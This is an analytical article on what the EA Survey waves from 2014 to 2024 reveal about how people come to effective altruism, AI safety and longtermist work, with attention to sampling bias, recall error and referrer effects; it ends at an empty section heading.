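# The EA Survey as evidence on how people enter AI safety and longtermist work

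## What the EA Survey asks and who answers it

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with money and careers. Its members work on problems as different as malaria and factory farming, and a good number work on risks from advanced AI. Many hold some version of longtermism, the view that effects on the very long-term future are the most important consideration, or one of the most important, in choosing how to do good. The EA Survey is a recurring online questionnaire for people in or near the movement. It covers demographics, careers and views on which problems deserve resources. Two of its questions are about how people got involved in EA, which is why the survey comes up in discussions of where AI safety and longtermist workers come from.

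A few names recur throughout. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation founded in 2018, runs the survey. 80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that gives career advice through a website, a podcast and one-to-one calls. In 2025 it began focusing on helping the arrival of human-level AI go well. LessWrong is an online forum about reasoning and AI that grew up around Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing. Astral Codex Ten, formerly Slate Star Codex, is a blog by Scott Alexander with many readers in the same communities.

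### Eight waves since 2014

Two small EA organisations, .impact and Charity Science, released the first survey in May 2014. Hurford, Reese and colleagues report in *The 2014 Survey of Effective Altruists* that 2,408 people loaded the page. Of these, 1,146 answered whether they could "however loosely" be described as an EA, and the analysis covers the 813 who said yes. By 2018 the survey was a project of Rethink Charity, with analysis by Rethink Priorities, and by 2020 Rethink Priorities described the survey as its own. David Moss has worked on the analysis from the first wave to the latest, so the series has more continuity than the changes of owner suggest.

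The survey had no full waves in 2016, 2021 or 2023, although the organisers have often called it annual. The published counts measure slightly different things. For the three waves from 2015 to 2018, *EA Survey 2018 Series* (Whetstone and Hurford, 2018) gives the number of people "reached", which is larger than the number who answered any particular question.

| Wave | Count | What the count covers |
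|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 813 | Self-described EAs |
| 2015 | 2,904 | People reached |
| 2017 | 1,837 | People reached |
| 2018 | 3,537 | People reached; 2,593 answered the first-heard question |
| 2019 | about 2,500 | Implied by 2,137 first-heard answers, or 85% |
| 2020 | 2,166 | Valid responses |
| 2022 | over 3,500 | Respondents |
| 2024 | 2,078 | Respondents |

The number of responses depends on how hard each organisation promotes the survey, how long it stays open and how many people are willing to fill it in again, so the table is not a good measure of EA's growth. The fall of about 40% between 2022 and 2024 could come from any of these factors or from a smaller movement.

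There is no sign of an EA Survey wave for 2025 or 2026. *2025 Results, 2026 Plans and Funding Needs* (Davis, Greig and colleagues, November 2025) lists Rethink Priorities' survey work, including studies of how people use language models and a second round of Pulse, a poll on what the American public knows of EA. It mentions no new EA Survey, either in that work or among the projects for 2026. In February 2026, Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* still reported answers from the 2024 wave. Rethink Wellbeing's early 2026 questionnaire on EAs' mental health and productivity is a separate project. The newest answers therefore come from the 2024 wave, which opened on 9 December 2024 (Sleegers and Moss, 2024, *Please Take the EA Survey 2024*). The last three waves came two years apart, so another would be due about now.

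### Two questions about getting in

Respondents answer the first-heard question by picking one option from a fixed list of sources, which includes "Other" and "I don't remember". Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2018* gives that year's wording as "How did you first hear about Effective Altruism?" In 2019 and 2020 the question began with "Where" instead of "How".

Respondents can choose as many answers as they like to the question about getting involved. In *EA Survey 2019*, Moss gives the older wording, which asked "Which factors were important in 'getting you into' effective altruism" and added "or altering your actions in its direction". Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020* has a shorter version, which asks which factors "were important for [them] getting involved in EA". The difference is small, but someone who read a charity evaluator's website in 2015 and redirected a monthly donation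 had altered their actions in EA's direction without clearly getting involved in EA.

Suppose a student called Ines has dinner with a friend who explains effective altruism and mentions 80,000 Hours. Over the next few months she reads much of the 80,000 Hours website. The following autumn she joins the EA group at her university, and after a term of discussions she changes her degree. To the first-heard question Ines answers "Personal contact", and nothing else she did leaves a trace there. To the getting-involved question she can tick personal contact, 80,000 Hours and the EA group. In the first set of results she adds one to the friend's column and nothing to the other two. In the second she adds one to all three, which is why those percentages sum to well over 100. (The average respondent in 2024 who ticked anything ticked 3.7 factors.)

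Even in the second answer, Ines cannot say that the group mattered ten times as much as the website, or that she would have found the group without her friend. She might leave the friend out altogether if one dinner seems too slight to count as "important". Neither question covers what she went on to work on, so if she becomes an AI safety researcher, her answers will describe how she came to EA but not how she moved from there to AI safety.

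The options also overlap. If the friend had just sent a link, Ines could reasonably have chosen either "Personal contact" or "80,000 Hours". In 2019, 92 people said they first heard of EA from 80,000 Hours and added details. Moss found that 17% of them described a personal contact, such as a friend who passed on the website. The list of options has changed too. In 2018 many people could not find their source on it and wrote it in under "Other", where about 30% of comments named the philosopher Peter Singer and 19% a podcast. By 2022 the list had 20 options, but 283 people still chose "Other". Sleegers and Moss (*EA Survey 2022*) moved 116 of them into existing categories by hand.

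### The engagement scale

The survey also asks respondents to rate how engaged they are with effective altruism and its community, on a scale of five levels:

1. No engagement: the person has heard of EA but does not engage with its content or ideas.
2. Mild engagement: a few articles, podcasts or events, for example one EA book or about five hours on the 80,000 Hours website.
3. Moderate engagement: more of the same, for example a subscription to the 80,000 Hours podcast or regular visits to a local group. The person sometimes considers EA principles when deciding about a career or donations.
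4. Considerable engagement: extensive contact, for example attending an EA Global conference, applying for career coaching or organising a meetup. The person often considers EA principles in such decisions.
5. High engagement: the person makes heavy use of EA principles and is heavily involved in the community, perhaps running a group full time or working at an organisation aligned with EA.

Rethink Priorities usually combines these levels into two groups, low engagement (1 to 3) and high engagement (4 and 5). In 2019, each group made up roughly half the sample.

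The scale measures attachment to EA, so it is a poor guide to how much someone contributes to any particular problem. A person could work full time on AI safety, care little for the EA community and accurately choose level 2. A reader commenting on *EA Survey 2022* also objected that the finding that highly engaged people consider EA Global important may be circular, because the scale gives attending EA Global as an example of considerable engagement. The survey team replied that respondents do not treat the examples as a checklist. In 2020, just over 45% of highly engaged respondents had never attended EA Global, and about 32% of those who had attended put themselves at level 3 or below. Personal contacts, which the scale does not mention, also matter much more to highly engaged respondents than to others. The reply is convincing for the broad pattern, but the figure for EA Global itself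 may still be somewhat inflated.

### A sample without a list

Nobody keeps a list of effective altruists, and as Hurford and colleagues pointed out in 2014, it is hard to know who is an EA without asking them first. A survey of EAs therefore can't work like a poll of Americans, which can draw names at random from a list of phone numbers or addresses, follow up with people who don't answer, and give more weight to groups that are underrepresented relative to the census.

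Surveying the general public to find people engaged with effective altruism would be too slow to be practical. When Rethink Priorities surveyed about 6,000 Americans for another purpose, around 150 plausibly knew what effective altruism was, and at most three of those seemed to have any real engagement with it. At that rate, finding 500 engaged people would require surveying at least a million Americans.

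The survey is opt-in. The organisers spread a link through newsletters, forums, blogs, local groups and emails to past participants, and anyone who sees it can answer or pass it on. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* classes this as a non-probability sample, part convenience sample (people who see the link and choose to answer) and part snowball sample (people recruited by other participants). Nobody can calculate an overall response rate without knowing how many eligible people saw the link. The size of the population is also uncertain. Rethink Priorities cites estimates of "active" EAs from about 4,700 to about 13,000, and a few hundred thousand on the widest definition.

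The confidence intervals in the reports do not account for this, because they assume that respondents are a random sample of all EAs, which they are not. In 2024, men made up 68.8% of respondents, with a 95% interval from 66.7% to 70.9%. In 2020, 59% of the people who came through a link shared by another respondent were men, compared with 83% of those who came through an email to previous participants. If more respondents came through emails and fewer through shared links, the overall percentage of men could rise by far more than two points without any change in the movement.

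The mix of referrers, the channels through which respondents reach the survey, has changed a great deal. The table shows the three largest identified channels in four of the waves.

| Wave | Largest | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | LessWrong, 35% | EA Facebook group, 20% | Personal contact, 15% |
| 2018 | EA Newsletter, 35% | EA Forum, 12% | Link from a friend, 12% |
| 2022 | EA Forum, 29% | 80,000 Hours, 21% | Link shared by a respondent, 12% |
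| 2024 | Direct email, 29.4% | 80,000 Hours, 18.5% | Astral Codex Ten, 14.6% |

In 2020, 80,000 Hours referred 25% of respondents, more than any other source and up from 6% in 2018. The mix of referrers can affect the results because several of them are also possible answers to survey questions, such as where people first heard of EA. People who read LessWrong are more likely both to see a survey link there and to have first heard of EA there. LessWrong supplied over a third of respondents in 2014 but under 1% in 2018 and 2022, so some of its decline as a reported route into EA may come from how the organisers found respondents. Rethink Priorities has tested how much the results change when it excludes everyone who came from one large referrer.

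### Who is probably missing

People with a light connection to EA are the most likely to be missing from the survey. The organisers have tried to reach them. In 2024 they invited anyone engaged with the community, "however loosely", and in 2022 they posted an appeal on LessWrong titled *Vaguely interested in Effective Altruism?* (2022). Only 27 of that year's more than 3,500 respondents came through LessWrong. Most respondents place themselves at engagement level 3 or above, and Rethink Priorities itself suspects that less engaged people are under-represented.

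Rough participation figures support the suspicion. Rethink Priorities reports informal estimates that 39% of staff in an Oxford office shared by EA organisations took the survey, as did 40% of EA Forum users and 43% of local group members. The 2018 survey reached 19% of the members of Giving What We Can, who pledge to donate a tenth of their income. These members have made a serious commitment, but many have no particular reason to read an EA forum. Donors who follow the recommendations of the charity evaluator GiveWell are probably even harder to reach. The survey also misses most people who have left the movement, so it has little data on what first brought them in. It was never meant to cover people who work on AI safety without any tie to EA.

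To correct for this, the organisers would need a true figure from outside the survey. Rethink Priorities explains that if they knew women made up 20% of EA Global attendees, but found only 10% among the attendees who answered, they could give each of those women's answers about double weight. No such figure exists for EA as a whole. "Without a benchmark, how would we know?" Rethink Priorities asks in the chapter about the sample's representativeness, and it sees little potential for reweighting.

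In an early attempt to get a benchmark, Hurford and colleagues messaged 200 randomly chosen members of the EA Facebook group in 2014 and offered them a chance to win $250, but only 28 replied. These 28 did not differ significantly from the 165 people who had come to the survey through the group unprompted, but a sample that small can only detect large differences. Students made up 35% of the random sample and 53% of the volunteers, and even this difference was not statistically significant.

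### Remembering the first time

Respondents may also misremember how they first heard of EA. In 2024 they were 32.4 years old on average and had first got involved in EA at 26.7, so the typical respondent was recalling a moment from nearly six years earlier that may have seemed trivial at the time.

The 2014 survey provides an unplanned test of recall over a much shorter period, because the organisers tracked which link each person had clicked and also asked how they had found the survey. Only 45% of those who arrived by the LessWrong link named LessWrong, and only 22% of those who arrived by the link for the EA Facebook group named the group. Faulty memory need not explain all of the mismatch, since a friend may have forwarded the link or a person may have seen it in both places. Hurford and colleagues also allow that people may have "unreliable memories about these matters", which would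 mean they had forgotten something very recent.

Respondents in 2019 were similarly unsure about the first-heard question itself. Seventy-five people who chose "I don't remember" also left a comment, and most of them named a fairly specific source with a caveat. Moss found that 23% of these comments mentioned Peter Singer and 18% LessWrong. Others chose "Other" because they could not decide between two sources. People probably remember a famous name or a website they still visit better than a passing remark from an acquaintance, though nobody has measured this in the survey.

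Asking the same people again would be one way to measure errors in recall. The 2024 wave made that harder because, to save people time, Sleegers and Moss let returning respondents who had consented have some of their 2022 answers filled in. If the answer about how they first heard of EA was carried over, a mistake made in 2022 would reappear in 2024 and look like a consistent memory.

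## The routes respondents report, and how firm the figures are

In 2024, more respondents first heard of EA from someone they knew than from any other source, with 80,000 Hours close behind. When respondents selected everything that had been important for their getting involved, 80,000 Hours came first by a wide margin.

| Route | First heard of EA there | Important for getting involved |
|---|---|---|
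| Personal contact | 17.9% | 45.0% |
| 80,000 Hours | 15.8% | 59.2% |
| Book, article or blog post | 12.7% | no single figure |
| Astral Codex Ten | 8.4% | 25.4% |
| EA group | about 8% | 30.6% |
| GiveWell | under 5% | 34.2% |

Few people first hear of EA through GiveWell, but a third of respondents credit it with getting them involved. Moss found the same pattern for Giving What We Can in 2019, when 2.5% of respondents had first heard of EA there and 25.2% said it was important in getting them involved. For EA Global, the figures were 0.2% and about 10%. People mostly reach these organisations after hearing of EA, so the first-heard question alone understates their influence.

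### Friends, Peter Singer and Sam Harris

Of the 201 people who gave details about their personal contact in 2024, 35.3% mentioned a friend and 16.9% a family member or partner. Another 12.9% named a specific individual, usually someone well known in EA, so some of these contacts may have been public figures rather than friends.

Among the 111 people who first heard of EA from a book, 29.7% mentioned *Doing Good Better* by William MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded 80,000 Hours. Two of Peter Singer's books came next: 20.7% mentioned *The Life You Can Save* and 9% mentioned *The Most Good You Can Do*. A further 9% mentioned a Singer book without giving its title. Still, more people name Singer than MacAskill when articles and blog posts are counted too. Yudkowsky's novel-length fan fiction, *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, was mentioned by 4.5%. That figure understates its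 role, because many of its readers choose LessWrong as their answer. In 2019, Moss found that 24% of the comments from people who chose LessWrong mentioned it.

The podcast route depends heavily on one show. Of the 136 people who first heard of EA on a podcast, 50.7% named *Making Sense*, hosted by the writer Sam Harris, and no other named show reached 10%. In 2022 the show's share was 62.6%. Podcasts introduced 15.2% of the respondents who got involved in 2020, and Rethink Priorities traced 59% of these to Harris. A commenter on *EA Survey 2022* from Giving What We Can attributed much of that jump to an episode about Harris's company taking a giving pledge, which had needed a lot of work behind the scenes. Podcasts became less common among people who joined after 2022. These figures offer relatively little evidence about what an organisation would gain by putting its staff on other shows.

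Men and women report different routes. In 2024 a personal contact introduced about 25% of women and 15% of men to EA, while Astral Codex Ten introduced 9.9% of men and 3.4% of women. A few male-dominated sources do not appear to account for most of EA's gender imbalance. When Moss removed everyone who had come through LessWrong, Slate Star Codex or a podcast from the 2019 sample, the proportion of women rose only from about 28% to 31%. The largest difference by ethnicity in 2024 was for 80,000 Hours, which introduced 22.4% of non-White respondents and 13.4% of White respondents.

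### Ten years of change

The share of respondents who first heard of EA through 80,000 Hours has grown more than the share for any other source. It was about 3–5% in 2014 and 2015, 9.6% in 2019, 12.8% in 2020, 13.5% in 2022 and 15.8% in 2024. The share for EA groups rose from 3% in 2015 to about 8% and has stayed there. The share for personal contact rose from around 15% to 22.6% in 2022, then fell to 17.9%.

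In the survey team's current series, LessWrong's share fell from 39.1% in 2014 to single digits in 2024. Hurford and colleagues originally reported a lower 2014 figure of 31.4% (255 of 813 respondents). The team has standardised the answer options across waves but gives no specific reason for the higher figure. Excluding the 92 people who answered "Other" and the 68 who gave no answer would produce 39.1% (255 of 653). But the same exclusion would put 80,000 Hours at 6.3% in 2014, above the 3–5% in the current series. The later analyses also seem to use more 2014 responses than the original did, since they give the gender of 863 people. The difference remains unexplained, and readers can check only the 31.4% against published counts.

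LessWrong was the largest source in 2014 on either figure. The sample probably exaggerated its lead, because the organisers shared the survey on LessWrong but not on the websites of 80,000 Hours, Giving What We Can or GiveWell. Hurford and colleagues had one outside check, a survey that 80,000 Hours ran of its own members. LessWrong came second among the places where those members had learned of EA, behind the Centre for Effective Altruism, which then housed both 80,000 Hours and Giving What We Can. LessWrong's high position is therefore unlikely to be due only to who saw the link. By late 2015 its share had dropped to 20%, according to .impact's *The 2015 Survey of Effective Altruists*, although another 20% of respondents skipped the question.

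The answers about getting involved have moved in similar directions. The share citing 80,000 Hours rose from about 20% in 2014 to 59.2% in 2024. Personal contact stayed near 30% until 2020, then jumped to 44% in 2022. LessWrong fell from 44.1% to around 20% by 2017 and has been stable since, even though few respondents now first hear of EA there. The apparent drop for "the online EA community" between 2022 and 2024 is probably an artefact, because the 2024 questionnaire offered the EA Forum as a separate option for the first time, and people who would once have ticked the broader answer could choose that instead.

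### Shares, counts and people who left

A source's share of newcomers can fall even if it brings in as many people as before. In the 2018 sample, a little over 200 people had first heard of EA in each of the earlier years, around 2009 to 2012, compared with 700 in 2017. A website that brought in 50 people every year would have fallen from 25% of newcomers to 7%. Rethink Priorities therefore also looked at the counts, and found that most sources were bringing in more people over time. The exceptions were LessWrong and Giving What We Can, whose counts had both fallen since 2015.

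Those counts all come from one wave, so changes in how the organisers promoted the survey from year to year cannot explain them. Dropout would also tend to hide such a decline, since the people who joined earliest have had the most time to leave. The evidence of a real fall is therefore fairly good for LessWrong. It is less clear for Giving What We Can, because its local chapters became EA groups around 2017, and people who would once have named the organisation may now name a group. GiveWell has brought in similar raw numbers across waves, according to the survey team's comments on *EA Survey 2022*, although its share has shrunk since the early years. Raw totals are also hard to compare, because the waves differ so much in size.

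The overall percentages change slowly from wave to wave because each wave covers everyone who still answers, no matter when they joined. To see more recent changes, the team groups respondents into cohorts by the year or period in which they got involved. In 2024, 80,000 Hours had introduced 24.6% of the newest cohort, compared with 15.8% of the whole sample.

Comparing cohorts can also mislead, because only people who stayed can answer the survey. If 100 people joined through podcasts in 2015 and another 100 through friends, and 20 of the first group and 40 of the second remain in 2024, the 2015 cohort will appear to have come mostly through friends. A 2024 cohort with an even split would then look like a surge in podcasts, even though recruitment had not changed. Rethink Priorities gives this warning about its 2020 results, and adds that people may drop out of the survey without leaving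 EA. The potential for bias is large, since roughly three quarters of the 2022 respondents whom the team could have recognised by login or email address did not reappear in 2024.

Two successive reports cover the people who first heard of EA in 2018. In the 2018 survey, 25% of them named 80,000 Hours. A year later, Moss put the figure at 17%. Dropout may account for some of the difference, but the 2018 survey also ran partway through the year, the list of options changed, and different people answered. An eight-point gap for nearly the same group is a reason not to read much into small differences between neighbouring cohorts. The long rise of 80,000 Hours, from under 5% of the early cohorts to about a quarter of the newest, is too large to dismiss on these grounds.

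### Taking out a referrer

Changes in which organisations refer people to the survey are a more direct threat to the trend. Mulcahy, Barnett and Hurford (2017), in *EA Survey 2017 Series*, cautioned that groups had varied in how much they promoted the survey. In the comments, someone from 80,000 Hours said the organisation had mentioned it only briefly, at the end of one newsletter. The commenter thought heavier promotion could probably have more than doubled the number of submissions and tilted them towards people who had found EA through 80,000 Hours. By 2020 the organisation was the survey's largest referrer.

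The survey team tests for this by recalculating the results without anyone who arrived through a given referrer.

| Wave and referrer removed | Answer | All respondents | Without that referrer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, 80,000 Hours | First heard from 80,000 Hours | 12.8% | about 8% |
| 2020, 80,000 Hours | 80,000 Hours important | about 50% | about 45% |
| 2024, 80,000 Hours | First heard from 80,000 Hours | 15.8% | 11.5% |
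| 2024, 80,000 Hours | 80,000 Hours important | 59.2% | 53.2% |
| 2024, Astral Codex Ten | First heard from Astral Codex Ten | 8.4% | 4.6% |
| 2024, Astral Codex Ten | Astral Codex Ten important | 25.4% | 16.8% |

The two percentages for each answer also imply how the removed people responded. In 2024, 80,000 Hours sent 18.5% of respondents and the other 81.5% came by other channels. If 11.5% of that larger group first heard of EA from 80,000 Hours, the share among those it sent must be:

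(15.8 − 0.815 × 11.5) / 0.185 ≈ 35%

People who reached the survey through 80,000 Hours were about three times as likely as other respondents to have first heard of EA there. This assumes that both groups answered the question at similar rates.

Rethink Priorities calls full exclusion, which gives the 11.5% figure, "an extreme over-correction", because people who discovered EA through 80,000 Hours are also more likely to hear about the survey from it. Even if every effective altruist took the survey, many of those people would still arrive through the 80,000 Hours link, and removing them would lower the organisation's share below the true figure. Rethink Priorities' methodology chapter sketches a milder test, which gives a referrer's respondents less weight instead of none. If the people 80,000 Hours sent to the survey in 2024 are given half weight, the share of respondents who first heard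 of EA through it is about 13.9%.

The true figure could also be higher than 15.8%. Many people who read 80,000 Hours have little other contact with EA, and the survey may be more likely to miss them than committed members. The test does show that the organisation ranks high even without the respondents it referred. When they are removed, it drops from second to third as a first-heard source and stays first for getting involved. Its figure also still grows, from about 8% in 2020 to 11.5% in 2024.

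The evidence for a revival of Astral Codex Ten is much weaker. Its first-heard share rose from 4.4% in 2022 to 8.4% in 2024, but the blog referred 14.6% of respondents to the 2024 survey, while the team's list of channels for 2022 had no separate entry for it. Excluding the people it referred lowers the 2024 figure to 4.6%, almost the same as in 2022. Full exclusion over-corrects here as well, so some of the increase may be real, but the survey gives little evidence of it.

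Removing the blog's readers also raises the proportion of respondents who call an EA group important, from 30.6% to 33.4%. The 2022 figure was 36.8%, so nearly half of the apparent decline since then could come from the change in who answered the survey.

Checks that avoid the survey's own channels are harder to find. The EA Facebook group required everyone who joined to say how they had heard of EA, and in late 2017 its moderators collected 100 of these answers. Mulcahy and colleagues compared them with the answers of 406 survey respondents who belonged to the group and had got involved in 2016 or 2017. Of those respondents, 19% named a personal contact and 10% named 80,000 Hours, and the authors judged that the two sources matched closely. The check is small and covers only one part of the community, but the Facebook answers came from people who had not chosen to take a survey.

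### Which routes go with high engagement

Personal contacts and groups stand out among highly engaged respondents, those at the top two levels of the five-level scale. The 2024 figures are:

| Route | First heard there: high / low engagement | Important for getting involved: high / low engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Personal contact | 19.9% / 15.6% | 60.9% / 26.5% |
| EA group | 10.1% / 6.4% | 40.5% / 19.0% |
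| 80,000 Hours | 13.9% / 18.2% | 62.1% / 55.8% |
| Astral Codex Ten | 5.4% / 11.9% | 20.6% / 31.0% |

Part of this is explained by how long people have been in EA. Recent joiners tend to be less engaged, so a source that has recruited many of them will seem to attract less committed people than it does. In 2019, Moss found that where people first heard of EA did not significantly predict their engagement in a regression. He also noted that being in a group may itself make people more engaged, so groups may not be recruiting unusually keen people. Some evidence from 2020 suggested that people recruited through Slate Star Codex were less engaged, even after accounting for time in EA.

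The 2018 data suggested that routes differ mainly in how many people they bring in. Rethink Priorities treated EA Forum membership, which about 20% of respondents had, as a sign of deeper involvement. The number of Forum members from each route correlated almost perfectly with its total number of recruits (r = 0.929, where 1 is an exact straight-line relationship). The correlation was 0.970 for people who had taken the Giving What We Can pledge and 0.989 for those who had changed career because of EA or expected to.

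These correlations are less informative than they look because every Forum member is also counted in the total and the sources differ greatly in size. If one source has 400 recruits and another has 40, the first will have far more Forum members even if the second turns its recruits into members at twice the rate. Such a high correlation rules out the idea that most committed people come from a few small, select channels, but it doesn't show that all channels produce committed people at the same rate. Survivorship could also mislead, as Rethink Priorities pointed out, because a group that drove away everyone except its keenest recruits would seem excellent by this measure.

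EA Global has the widest proportional gap between the two engagement groups. In 2024, 24.9% of highly engaged respondents called it important, against 3.3% of the rest. A reader of *EA Survey 2022* thought this kind of result was circular. In his reply, David Moss accepted that engaged people are more likely to have attended the conference, and so have more opportunity to call it important. He did not accept that the engagement scale's mention of the conference creates the pattern, and predicted that deleting all such examples from the scale would change little. As a test, he scored people by how many EA activities they had done instead of by their self-ratings, and the results were almost identical.

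He also argued that if the answers merely reflected exposure, respondents should have cited books more often than groups, because more of them had read an EA book than had been to a group. They cited groups considerably more often. That argument looks weaker on the 2024 figures, where 40.5% of highly engaged respondents chose a group and 36.1% a book. The activity score is better evidence and largely resolves the complaint about wording. Whether EA Global makes people more engaged is a separate question because, as Moss noted in 2019, the people who get to attend are already more engaged.

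## What the data show about entry into AI safety and longtermist work

The published figures on routes cover only how people got involved in EA. Anyone using them as evidence about AI safety work has to infer how people then came to worry about AI, and how some of them found jobs in the field. Many people hear of EA and never take much interest in AI, while others come to think that AI risk deserves more of EA's money than any other problem but make their careers in other fields, such as accounting. The survey has plenty of data on respondents' concern about AI but hardly any on their jobs in AI safety.

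### Few respondents with AI safety experience

Rethink Charity's careers report on the 2019 survey lists the areas in which respondents had at least three years of work experience or graduate study. Of the 1,206 people who answered, 103 had that much experience in machine learning, and only 13 (1%) had it in technical AI safety. Among LessWrong members, 4% had that much experience in technical AI safety. The threshold excluded recent starters, who were probably a large part of such a young field, so more than 13 respondents may have been working in it.

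The report compares careers with preferred causes and with membership of groups such as LessWrong, but not with where people first heard of EA. Thirteen people spread over a dozen or more sources would have been too few for that comparison. No other wave's published results seem to link a route to a job in AI safety. The 2018 figures on career changes do not show such a link because they do not separate moves into AI safety from other moves, such as to a malaria charity.

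The survey team could probably get direct evidence from its later data by splitting the respondents who work on AI by where they first heard of EA, although the numbers for the smaller sources would still be low. Moss has reported cause ratings for more than 500 respondents who work at EA organisations and about 800 who work directly on a cause, and both groups gave AI risk and biosecurity the highest priority.

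### Which routes go with concern about AI

In a comment on the 2018 results, Moss reported that 26% of respondents who favoured AI risk or the long-term future had first heard of EA through LessWrong, compared with 12% of the whole sample. These two percentages are enough to work out how much more common such supporters were among LessWrong arrivals:

P(supporter | LessWrong) / P(supporter) = P(LessWrong | supporter) / P(LessWrong) = 0.26 / 0.12 ≈ 2.2

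People who came through LessWrong were therefore about 2.2 times as likely to be supporters as the average respondent, and about 2.6 times as likely as people who came by any other route. The survey's recruitment can't explain much of this, because LessWrong referred under 1% of respondents that year. Moss found little difference for other sources, apart from correspondingly lower percentages.

Still, 74% of the supporters had first heard of EA somewhere else. It is also unclear whether EA much influenced the views of those who came from LessWrong. AI was a main subject of the site, so many of them may have worried about it before they heard of EA.

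Rethink Charity's *EA Survey 2019 Series* used regressions to try to separate routes into EA from other influences. Holding the other factors constant, the odds of rating AI risk a top priority were 2.5 times as high for LessWrong members as for non-members (95% interval 1.8 to 3.4). If 25% of comparable non-members gave it the top rating, about 45% of members would. The odds of giving AI risk a higher priority were 1.9 times as high for people who got into EA through 80,000 Hours as for others (1.5 to 2.4). Rethink Charity thought these estimates were probably too high. The models also explained only 2–11% of the variation in cause ratings, so knowing someone's route and memberships would be little help in guessing their views.

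Respondents that year also had to choose a single broad cause. LessWrong members were about 20 percentage points more likely than non-members to choose the long-term future, and people who had received coaching from 80,000 Hours were 15 points more likely. Those who got involved through The Life You Can Save, an organisation that grew out of Peter Singer's book, were 16 points more likely to choose global poverty. Some of these gaps probably arose because people sought out organisations that already shared their concerns.

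In response to a reader's question in 2024 about how many people 80,000 Hours was introducing to global health and animal welfare, Moss gave figures from the 2022 survey that make the organization look less distinctive. For each cause, the table combines the people who rated it a near-top priority with those who rated it a top priority.

| Cause and group | First heard from 80,000 Hours | All respondents |
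|---|---|---|
| Global poverty, everyone | 65.9% | 68.0% |
| Global poverty, joined 2021 or later | 70.0% | 73.4% |
| Animal welfare, everyone | 35.6% | 41.9% |
| Animal welfare, joined 2021 or later | 35.7% | 43.4% |

Respondents recruited through 80,000 Hours supported global poverty almost as often as everyone else, and animal welfare somewhat less often. Because the organisation brings in so many people, it was the second-largest source, after personal contacts, of respondents who gave global poverty the top rating.

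These figures do not cover AI risk, and readers cannot infer those ratings from the other causes because respondents could rate several causes highly. The recruits could be more worried about AI than average, as the 2019 regression suggests, and still care about poverty as much as others. They all joined before 80,000 Hours changed its focus in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025), so later recruits may differ.

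### Many longtermists started with another cause

In 2019, 42% of the 1,944 people who answered said they now prioritised a different cause from the one they had favoured when they joined EA. Of those who described the change, 57% had moved away from global poverty. Among respondents who chose the long-term future as their single broad cause, 55% had changed cause since joining, compared with 16% of those who chose global poverty. Moss later said that about 60% of longtermists had once prioritised something else, and that this share had been consistent over time.

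This weakens the first-heard question as evidence about AI safety. Suppose someone finds GiveWell while looking for a good malaria charity, joins an EA group two years later and comes to worry about AI after arguing with people there. They would correctly answer "GiveWell" to the first-heard question, even though the group led them to AI. They would mention the group in the question about getting involved only if they considered it important for getting into EA, and they were arguably already in EA when they joined. The 2019 question about changes of cause did not cover what had prompted them.

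*EA Survey: Cause Prioritization* (Elsey and Moss, 2024) reports on a supplementary survey of about 600 people, run from December 2023 to January 2024. Respondents estimated whether they would still have got involved if EA had not been significantly engaged with the causes that interested them most at the time. Of the respondents, 57.2% thought it at least probable that they would have, while 31.5% thought it more likely that they would not. If the same was true of people who later became longtermists, a sizeable minority of them might never have joined an EA that worked only on AI. This is a guess, because the published results do not break the answers down by cause.

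Concern about AI is also distinct from longtermism. In 2022, 46% of respondents agreed with a strong statement of longtermism and 37% disagreed. Average agreement fell very slightly by 2024, while the average rating of AI risk rose. A reader of the 2024 results pointed out that people who expect dangerous AI within ten years can worry about it for the sake of people alive today.

Moss replied that respondents who rated AI risk highly wanted to give almost twice as large a share of EA's resources to longtermist causes. However, the questionnaire labelled that category "Longtermist (including global catastrophic risks)", so someone worried only about the next decade could reasonably have put AI there. His better evidence is that people who agreed with the explicit statement of longtermism also tended to rate AI risk higher. The two views are correlated, but someone can work on AI safety without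 being a longtermist.

### Does engagement change people's views?

In 2024, 35% of respondents rated AI risk a top priority, compared with 30% for global health and poverty. High engagement was the strongest predictor of how people rated causes, ahead of age, gender, ethnicity, student status and the year they got involved. Highly engaged respondents wanted 38.9% of EA's resources to go to longtermist causes, and the rest wanted 29.7%.

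The gap between highly engaged and less engaged respondents looks wider in the 2022 answers. Elsey and Moss found that 47% of highly engaged respondents gave their highest rating only to longtermist causes, while 13% gave it only to "neartermist" ones, such as global poverty and mental health. Among less engaged respondents, the shares were 26% and 31%. In an earlier wave, the most popular causes at level 3 of the engagement scale were global poverty (29.8%) and climate change (19.5%), according to *New data suggests the ‘leaders’’ priorities represent the core of the community*, a post from 80,000 Hours.

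Engagement might change which cause people prioritise, or people who prioritise causes other than AI risk might leave. Either could produce the same percentages. Suppose that 100 people join, 70 of whom prioritise global poverty and 30 AI risk. If 20 of the poverty supporters switch to AI risk, the group ends up evenly split. It also ends up evenly split if nobody switches but 40 of the poverty supporters leave. Asking the people prioritising AI risk whether they used to prioritise something else would distinguish the two cases, because 20 of the 50 would say yes in the first and none of the 30 would in the second.

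Over half of longtermists say they used to prioritise something else, so departures can't be the whole explanation. In 2019, highly engaged respondents were also more likely than less engaged ones to have changed cause. Unless a great many people misremember their earlier views, many changed their minds after joining.

There is also evidence that people leave. In 2019, differing cause preferences were the second most common reason respondents gave for a recent fall in their interest in EA. More recently, 16% of dissatisfied respondents who gave reasons mentioned too much focus on AI, existential risk or longtermism. These people were still close enough to EA to answer a survey, so those who had left altogether may well have felt this more strongly. One reader of the 2020 results knew many people who had lost interest partly because they thought the movement had become obsessed with speculation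 about the future. Moss agreed that such departures could explain part of the pattern.

He also noted that, in the 2020 data, people's cause preferences were more strongly associated with their engagement than with their time in EA. Even among people who had joined in the same year, the more engaged were more longtermist. This counts against the idea that everyone slowly drifts towards longtermism. Close involvement may change people's minds early on, or people may become more engaged because they already care about AI. Working at an EA-aligned organisation is an example of the highest engagement level, so a job in AI safety could itself raise someone's engagement rating.

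Following the same people over time would help separate these explanations. The survey team has already matched some respondents between 2022 and 2024 to see whether people with particular political views had changed their views or dropped out. It could do the same with ratings of AI risk.

### Open Philanthropy's surveys of people in the field

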